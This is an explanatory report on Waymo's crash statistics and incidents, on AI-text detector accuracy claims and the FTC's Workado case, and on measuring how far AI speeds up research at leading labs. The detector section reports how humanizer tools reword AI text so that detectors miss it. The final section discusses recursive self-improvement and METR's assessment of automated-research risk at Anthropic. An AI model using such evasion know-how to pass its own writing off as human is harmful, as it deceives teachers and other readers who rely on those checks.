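|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
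| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary (following an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear crashes per mile as human drivers, even though these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total and only about a sixth of the expected human total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, warns that its method does not measure crash rates. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 crashes include any in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

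Several omissions apply equally to both records. Police data doesn't count a parked car as a crashed vehicle, so Waymo leaves out its own properly parked cars. None of the five areas gets much snow, so both records include almost no driving in snow.

Crashes are more common late at night, but the researchers couldn't adjust for this because they had no data on human mileage by time of day. They also don't report deaths separately, because the cars haven't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Some serious crashes may be missing from Waymo's count, since the company needs the police report to confirm the injury and marks the case as unknown if it can't get one in time. But even 20 missing cases would bring the total only to 23, still 60 percent below the expected 58.

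The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Insurance claims help show whether Waymo's advantage comes only from having newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

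An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate in the study is nearly twice the injury-crash rate on its own page, so the institute probably counted milder crashes too. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as the exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

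This evidence shows that, on city streets in the places where they have driven most, Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Including freeway driving is unlikely to reverse the overall result. If a tenth of all miles were on freeways, Waymo's injury crash rate there would have to exceed the human rate by about 28 per million miles to cancel the advantage on streets. That excess is more than 40 times Waymo's own rate on streets. However, the average for city streets doesn't measure the risk to a road crew working in a closed freeway lane.

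### What a clean record shows

Waymo's page lists a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because its cars had none there. The risk isn't zero, and a short calculation shows how large it could be.

If the chance of a failure on each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives np = ln 20, or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is:

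p ≈ 3/n

Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so the upper limit there is 3/8.6, or 0.35 serious crashes per million miles. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the clean record there is too short to show, by itself, that Waymo is better than people at avoiding serious crashes. In Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven 67.1 million miles, the limit is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

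Pooling only the cities with no serious crashes would be unfair, because it selects them for their good results. Including all five areas adds 3 crashes, which raises the formula's numerator from 3 to about 7.75. Compared with the 58 expected crashes, that is still a reduction of at least 87 percent, if the human benchmark is right.

Deaths are much rarer, so comparing death rates takes far more miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, starts from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

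Waymo has now driven almost exactly RAND's distance, but this doesn't settle the question because Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes on its page. The American average is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets, since it includes rural roads and freeways.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the risk is the same for every mile. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, because separating them would leave too little data on each version. Its total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, so the newest software has driven only a fraction of that total, and a new fault could be too rare to affect the combined record.

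### How many kinds of case are still unseen?

A system can have a low overall failure rate and still regularly meet new kinds of trouble. If there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, and each happens once per 100 million miles on average, a fleet will meet one of them about every 100,000 miles.

After 271.3 million miles, the fleet would have had about 2,713 such encounters, an average of 2.7 for each kind. The chance that a particular kind hasn't come up is e^(−2.713), or 6.6 percent, so the fleet would still not have encountered about 66 of the 1,000 kinds.

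In real life nobody has the list of 1,000 kinds, so nobody can count the missing ones directly. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way round this, which Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / n

Here n is the number of cases seen so far. The formula works because a case removed at random from the records can stand in for the next one. No others of its kind will remain if that kind appeared only once, and the chance of picking such a case is the number of kinds seen once divided by n.

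In the example, about 180 kinds would have appeared exactly once. The estimate is 180/2,713, or 6.6 percent. This matches the true figure, though the calculation doesn't use the list. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would encounter about 40 strange situations a week, two or three of a kind it had never encountered. If the fleet doubled in size, it would at first encounter new kinds twice as often, even though each car drove as well as before.

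The estimate gives only the chance of meeting a new kind of situation, and a car may well do the right thing in a situation it has never seen. The result also depends on how finely someone divides situations into kinds. A stopped school bus with a police officer beside it could count as a new kind or as just another school bus. The estimate holds only if the next situation comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so a record from city streets can't show how many new situations to expect on a freeway.

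### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, others stopped in the middle of intersections, and human drivers had to steer around them. Waymo suspended its service.

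This was a rare case inside the operating limits. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had designed its system to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe before crossing. So many did this at once that the requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

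The cars could evidently handle one dark signal, and Waymo said the procedure had worked during smaller outages. The trouble came when thousands of signals went dark at once. The formulas above treat cases as independent, so they can badly underestimate the risk of an event that affects the whole fleet at the same time.

Crash comparisons also exclude cars that block an intersection without hitting anything. Waymo's safety record could be accurate and still omit the main harm its cars did that day, which was to hold up traffic while emergency services needed the roads.

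### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Waymo after one of its cars failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. The agency noted that Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. NHTSA inferred from that mileage and its contact with the company that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

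In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo traced its cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour between late September and mid-November, and no car hit anyone.

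Miles driven on earlier software couldn't have revealed this fault, which appeared only with the August release. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), schools in Austin reported five more incidents after the update, but Waymo refused their request to suspend service in the district.

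School buses are well within Waymo's operating limits. They are rare per mile driven, but they stop on ordinary streets every school day, and a city's schools can provide the locations and times. Waymo could have tested how its cars respond to them without waiting for encounters on the road.

NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 to check whether the fix had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, quoting the agency's filing, that "a majority" of the known incidents happened after the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

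Most of the incidents came after the update, but this is hard to interpret without the miles driven. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo finished the update, and the fleet has driven much more since. Even if the update cut incidents per mile by more than half, more of them could have happened after it than before. The later incidents do show that the update didn't solve the whole problem.

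### Floods and freeways

In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that in the incident that led to the recall, an empty car drove into standing water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit.

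The flood was a rare case within the operating limits at the time, and Waymo first responded by excluding such cases. According to NHTSA, the company tightened the weather restrictions on its service and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. This sensible precaution protects passengers immediately, but it also improves the safety record without making the cars any better at dealing with water. A reader comparing crash rates before and after would need to know that the limits had changed.

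Freeways, by contrast, were excluded at first. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* dates the start of Waymo's freeway service to November 2025. On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove into active construction zones, and the company paused its freeway routes that month. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the recall that followed to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

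Waymo's cars were back on California's freeways by November, when three entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The same week, another appeared to try to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers slow or hold the traffic behind them. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The bar remains until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

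Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and no car hit anything (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. Soon afterwards it issued two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One covers closed freeway lanes. The other covers cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and both apply to all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

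Of these events, the freeway incidents best fit the idea that failures happen in conditions nobody measured. Waymo had added freeways to its service but had driven too few miles on them to include them in its comparison. Lane closures are also common on freeways, so the situation was not unusual. But the evidence is about dangerous behaviour rather than injuries, and it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often on freeways than human drivers do. Police hand signals are different because officers also direct traffic on city streets. They did so during the San Francisco power cut, so one rare event can lead to several others.

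### The people who answer the cars' questions

When a Waymo car's software can't resolve a situation, the car can contact a person for information, but it still does the driving. Waymo calls this remote assistance and says the extra information helps the system understand "certain challenging or uncommon situations". Waymo also says an independent audit found that the programme follows industry best practice and that the cars count as autonomous.

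A medical screening system that returns no result for a blurred photograph also leaves the difficult case to a person. But a driverless car may need help sooner than a patient who can wait for an appointment, because the car may be blocking an intersection.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this division of labour in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Those people get less practice because the machine does the routine work, and they have to step in at difficult moments without having followed what led up to them. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may require the most investment in training.

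Part of her argument applies poorly to remote assistance. A plant operator may wait months for an emergency, while someone who answers questions from a large fleet can see unusual cases all day and get good at handling them. Her point about lack of context applies much better, because the remote assistant joins in the middle of a scene, in a place they may never have been, and has to answer quickly.

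On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The car stopped before any other vehicle did and sent an assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

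The software asked for help in the right case and asked the right question, but the remote agent made a mistake. A human driver might have done no better, since the NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, and five of them had ordinary drivers. Still, the mistake shows a weakness in the whole service, and a test of the software alone could easily have scored this case as a success. Waymo's crash statistics cover the whole service, including crashes where a remote agent made the error, so they can't show how well the software would do without help. Measuring that would require knowing how often the cars ask for help and how often the answers are wrong.

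The power cut exposed a different limit, the number of people available to answer the cars' requests. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes a minute. That is enough work for about 17 people. If a blackout makes every car send a request every five minutes, the work needs 200 people. A company with 40 on duty could answer 2,400 of the 12,000 requests in the first hour, leaving 9,600 waiting. Any service that sets its staffing by the average day will have the same problem when requests surge.

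After the blackout, Waymo set out to reduce the cars' confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when the fleet was small. It began giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests mean a shorter queue but also fewer human checks, so the change is an improvement only if the cars are usually right without them. The 7,000 crossings suggest that they are, at least at dark traffic lights.

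Roy (2025) reports in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* that experts concerned about disasters such as earthquakes and floods called for regulation of remote operations. An earthquake could be harder to handle than a power outage because it could bring dark signals, blocked roads and officers directing traffic all at once, and could also damage the phone networks that connect the cars to remote staff. A useful rule would require companies to show that they can clear the streets in such an emergency, since a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence that they can.

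## AI-text detectors: accuracy claims and the law on advertising

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Teachers use detectors to check essays, and marketers use them to find out whether their own AI-written copy sounds robotic. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags as AI-written. It can also miss text that an AI wrote. Its accuracy is the share of all texts it classifies correctly, which depends partly on the kind of text.

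In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, took action against a company that advertised its AI-text detector as 98 percent accurate. That figure came from a test on academic writing, but the company's customers typically submitted marketing copy and other ordinary prose.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold unlimited use of its detector for $49 a month. It advertised that the detector could tell human from AI-generated text with 98.3 percent accuracy, and that the training material included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in August 2025, Workado hadn't built or trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online as "roberta-academic-detector". They trained it only on research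 paper abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

The students also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Its best accuracy there was 74.5 percent, and it recognized only 53.2 percent of the AI-written texts. Workado used the academic result and did no tests of its own. If a tenth of its customers' texts were academic and the rest resembled the students' non-academic test texts, overall accuracy would be 0.1 × 98.3 + 0.9 × 74.5, or about 77 percent.

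In its April 2025 press release, the FTC called 53 percent the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, but in the complaint that figure is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If half of the test texts were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human-written texts, while a coin toss would identify half. The FTC's comparison of the detector to a coin toss is still fair for the customer it described, a marketer who submits only AI-written copy, because the detector's accuracy for that customer is the share of AI text it catches.

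Ordinary prose isn't necessarily harder to classify than academic prose. Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, describe 12 detectors from the same student project. One, trained on introductions to Wikipedia articles, classified 99.8 percent of such texts correctly. Workado's detector did badly on non-academic text at least partly because nobody had trained it for that. The students also trained detectors on both Wikipedia introductions and abstracts, and one of these did very well on the introductions but worse on the abstracts. Workado would still have had to test that detector on marketing copy and on text from newer models such as GPT-4.

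### The final order

The FTC's *Decision and Order* lets Workado make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims aren't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. Workado must keep its test data and any documents explaining why those data suit the product's expected uses. It must also email its subscribers about the case and file compliance reports. The order runs for 20 years and includes no fine. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

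Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to also require independent testing, and one of them wanted Workado to publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Workado can therefore comply by making no accuracy claim, which removes the false number without telling buyers where the detector works badly. The email to subscribers, whose wording the FTC prescribed, says that Workado lacked proof for the 98 percent claim but doesn't mention academic text or the 53 percent figure.

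### Turnitin's published limits

Turnitin, which sells software for checking student papers to about 16,000 institutions, launched an AI detector in April 2023. It expressed 98 percent confidence in the tool at launch, according to K-12 Dive. Seven weeks later, Turnitin (2023) admitted that "real-world use is yielding different results from our lab". It had run the detector on 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT and found that false positives were more common in documents scored as less than 20 percent AI-written. Turnitin added an asterisk to those scores as a warning. It also raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, because the detector was more accurate on longer texts.

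Turnitin's claim of a false-positive rate below 1 percent counts only papers in which the detector marks more than 20 percent of the sentences. In a white paper on an updated model, Turnitin (2024) reports that the model flagged 0.51 percent of 719,877 student papers from before 2019, or about 3,700 papers. An honest student's paper that scored 15 percent would not count as a false positive.

Turnitin has published a test of an earlier version of its detector without the length limit. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the false-positive rate rose significantly above the 1 percent target, and the gap in that rate between native and non-native English writers widened. On longer texts, neither group's rate differed significantly from the target.

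These limits protect honest students but miss some AI writing. A student who lets an AI write one paragraph in ten would probably score below 20 percent, and a 250-word answer gets no score. Turnitin reports the share of AI-written documents it catches, which was 91 percent in its standard test and 78 percent after an AI paraphrasing tool had reworded the documents. It doesn't quote an accuracy figure, because a program that labels every paper human-written would be 99 percent accurate on a set where 99 papers out of 100 are human-written.

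The University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin* correctly advises staff to disregard scores under 20 percent, but it misinterprets the 1 percent false-positive rate as the share of flags that are wrong. The rate is the share of human-written papers that are wrongly flagged. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers are AI-written. A detector that catches 91 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag about 18 AI papers and 10 human ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

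Since July 2024, Turnitin has shown an asterisk in place of any score below 20 percent and highlighted no text in those cases, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. Hiding the score is safer than showing it with a warning, which a teacher in a hurry can overlook.

### Non-native writers in 2023

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence against detectors. The study ran seven detectors on 91 human-written practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.22 percent, according to Liang's *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025). Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. The detectors were nearly perfect on essays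 by American eighth-graders.

The likely reason is that many detectors checked for low perplexity, meaning predictable word choices. Both AI text and the writing of people with a small vocabulary tend to be predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI-written.

This was a serious failure, but it's a poor guide to current detectors. Turnitin objected that the study hadn't included its detector and that all the essays were under 150 words, too short for its detector to score. Pangram, which sells a newer detector, reports that its product flagged none of the same 91 essays.

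In an independent study, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much influence. They found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Their main analysis counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts, but they report broadly similar main results with looser thresholds and with Pangram's detector.

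### Newer detectors on short and reworded text

Other recent tests also found few false positives. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of both detectors on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, and neither flagged any. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on each detector's false-positive rate at about 0.6 percent, but the limit is somewhat higher because each author contributed five passages. A third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19 of the passages, 16 of them fiction.

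Jabarian and Imas (2025) included passages of under 50 words, far below Turnitin's minimum, in the tests for *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Pangram still did well on these passages, but GPTZero missed many more of the AI-written ones. Jabarian and Imas left Originality.ai out of this comparison because it rejected some passages as too short, so the study doesn't show how well it does on the short passages it accepts.

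Results vary far more when someone is trying to avoid detection. Programs known as humanizers reword AI text to make it look human. Jabarian and Imas used one called StealthGPT. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, used Undetectable AI on abstracts that a model had written or rewritten.

| Text | Tested by | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
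| Human, about 500 words | Epoch AI | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Human, under 50 words | Jabarian and Imas | 0–2.5% flagged | 0–3.3% flagged |
| AI, simple prompt | Epoch AI | 0% missed | 1% missed |
| AI imitating a particular author | Epoch AI | 10% missed | 11% missed |
| AI, reworded by StealthGPT | Jabarian and Imas | Few missed | About half or more missed |
| AI, reworded by Undetectable AI | Karr and colleagues | 97–99% missed | 96% missed |

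The two humanizer studies used different texts and different versions of the detectors, so their different results don't show that Pangram got worse. But a detector that withstands one humanizer can evidently fail against another. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the reworded abstracts kept their meaning, and a student who hands in garbled text may get caught even if the detector misses it.

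Karr and colleagues also had a model polish published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the polished abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. They see this as a risk to honest writers who use AI only to improve their language. However, their prompt asked for a rewrite, not just corrected grammar, and GPTZero's "AI written" category deliberately includes human text rewritten by AI. Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the teacher allows, so it can't be determined from a detector's accuracy on purely human and purely AI text.

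False-positive tests mostly use old texts because nobody can be sure that people wrote the new ones. Karr and colleagues found no flags among 306 unedited abstracts from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of recent abstracts and GPTZero flagged 8.9 percent. Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent theology abstracts and 2 percent of recent chemistry abstracts. Theology's usual style can't fully explain this difference, since the older theology abstracts had no flags. Many of the recent authors probably used AI, but the data don't show how many, so the false-positive rate on current writing remains unknown.

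### What a company has to disclose

Section 5 of the FTC Act, the law behind the Workado case, prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC judges an advertisement by how a reasonable consumer would understand it, and the advertiser needs evidence for that meaning before making the claim. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the FTC took Workado to be claiming 98 percent accuracy "across all types of text". A test on research abstracts, however careful, can't support that claim. It is less clear what evidence would be enough. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), considers the standards for AI performance claims still under development.

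Workado's advertisements left out the restriction to academic text. The information was public, since the model's name includes the word "academic" and the students had posted their results, but a customer would first have had to find out which model Workado used. A footnote about research abstracts might not have made the 98 percent claim lawful. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC warned that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline.

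OpenAI disclosed in the small print of its GPT-5 announcement that the coding score left out 23 tasks, so a careful reader could work out what the score would be if the model had failed all of them. More of the people who need the warning see Turnitin's asterisk, because it appears where the teacher looks for the score.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. These rules, which didn't apply to Workado, require disclosure even from a company that advertises nothing. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also cover known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people.

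They probably wouldn't have applied, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include detectors for marketing copy. It does include systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests, though it's debatable whether that covers an essay written at home. The instructions also go to the university that uses the system, and an accused student may never see them.

The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as education, so a university should check which date is in force before relying on them.

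## AI research at the leading labs: the work that is not yet automated

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones. If AI takes over enough of that work, each generation of models could help produce a better one sooner, a process known as recursive self-improvement. People often judge how far this has gone by the share of code that AI writes. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. One of the company's engineers hadn't written any code in five months.

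A count of lines of code covers only the coding part of AI research. Somebody still has to decide which ideas to test, wait for training runs to finish, work out what the results mean and choose what to try next.

### Lines, tasks and hours

Suppose an engineer used to work 40 hours a week and make ten changes to the code, totaling 2,000 lines. AI now writes 1,800 of those lines but completes only four of the ten changes without help. Writing the 1,800 lines by hand used to take ten of the 40 hours. AI therefore does 90 percent of the work by lines, 40 percent by tasks and 25 percent by time.

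Only the share of time shows how much faster the engineer can work. The formula is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that goes to the automated part, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole job used to take one day, the untouched part still takes 1 − p of a day, and the automated part now takes p/s. The speed-up is the old total divided by the new one:

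| Share of time automated (p) | Automated part 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The engineer in the example could therefore finish the week's work at most 1.33 times as fast, even if AI wrote its 90 percent of the lines instantly.

If tasks that take up 10 percent of working time stay as slow as before, doing the rest 100 times as fast makes the whole job only about nine times as fast. A small remainder therefore affects the overall speedup far more than it affects a success rate, which a tenth of the cases can change by at most 10 points.

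### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Their research output may have grown less. If every result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, code output could grow only as fast as the other work did. A commenter on a note by METR's Thomas Kwa points out that if half the time went to other work, code output could at most double.

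By the same reasoning, eight times as much code would be possible only if writing code had taken at least 87.5 percent of engineers' time. That seems too high, so Anthropic is probably producing more code for each useful result. AI may write wordier code, or make it easy to build things nobody would have bothered to build by hand. Another commenter suggests that a company can test more product ideas this way but still find good ones about as often as before.

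Kwa is more optimistic, arguing that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

How much faster coding speeds up research depends largely on whether extra code can make up for less of the other work. Amdahl's law assumes that it can't. Economists often use a more flexible rule, the Cobb-Douglas function, under which the speed-up is s raised to the power p, where s is how many times faster coding becomes and p is the share of time it originally took. If coding takes half the time and becomes eight times as fast, this rule gives a speed-up of 2.8, while Amdahl's law gives 1.8. Cobb-Douglas also sets no upper limit on the speed-up from faster coding.

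*My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, gives a lower estimate of the speed-up in research engineering, about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. Part of the increase came from people moving to work where AI helps more, so the increase overstates the gain on the work they were doing before.

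### Google DeepMind's October finding and November interview

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, listed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" as a finding. It added that AI was automating some components of the work but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, while about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

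The 88 percent is a share of changes, so it is a poor measure of speed. Suppose all changes used to take equally long, and the other 12 percent now take no human time. If people still spend as long as before on each of the 88 percent, they get through changes only 1.14 times as fast. If AI has cut their time on each of those changes by nine tenths, they get through changes about 11 times as fast.

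Google's internal index of model capability is better evidence for its conclusion. The index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google attributed the difference to more computing power and organizational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He also credited it with a faster launch schedule but didn't claim that the process runs on its own (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

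These two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Improving a model tends to get harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, so a lab may need increasing help to maintain the same pace. AI could then be a major factor in progress without making it any faster. Releasing four versions in five weeks also doesn't mean that progress was four times as fast, since the versions differ in how they trade speed for depth. AI may also have become more useful after Google finished its October assessment. But the interview included no measurement to compare with the index, so the October finding is the better evidence for the period it covers.

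### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

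The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. These are the estimates that Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
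| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The wide range in the third row comes partly from the scale. The index has no natural unit, so whether 10 points near the top represent as much progress as 10 points lower down depends on assumptions about task difficulty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger than it was.

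METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part a year earlier. One employee said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

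In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji reported working about 12 times as fast on average with Anthropic's best internal model. METR considered this very loose evidence. Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling overall. If staff became 12 times as fast at 55 percent of the work and no faster at the rest, Amdahl's law would give an overall speed-up of about 2.

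METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in February to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence outside the survey.

### What "well-specified" leaves open

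METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which come with a stated goal. It includes work such as making a given program run faster, but not deciding whether the program is worth having. Choosing a research direction is particularly hard to train AI for, because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America cites it as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

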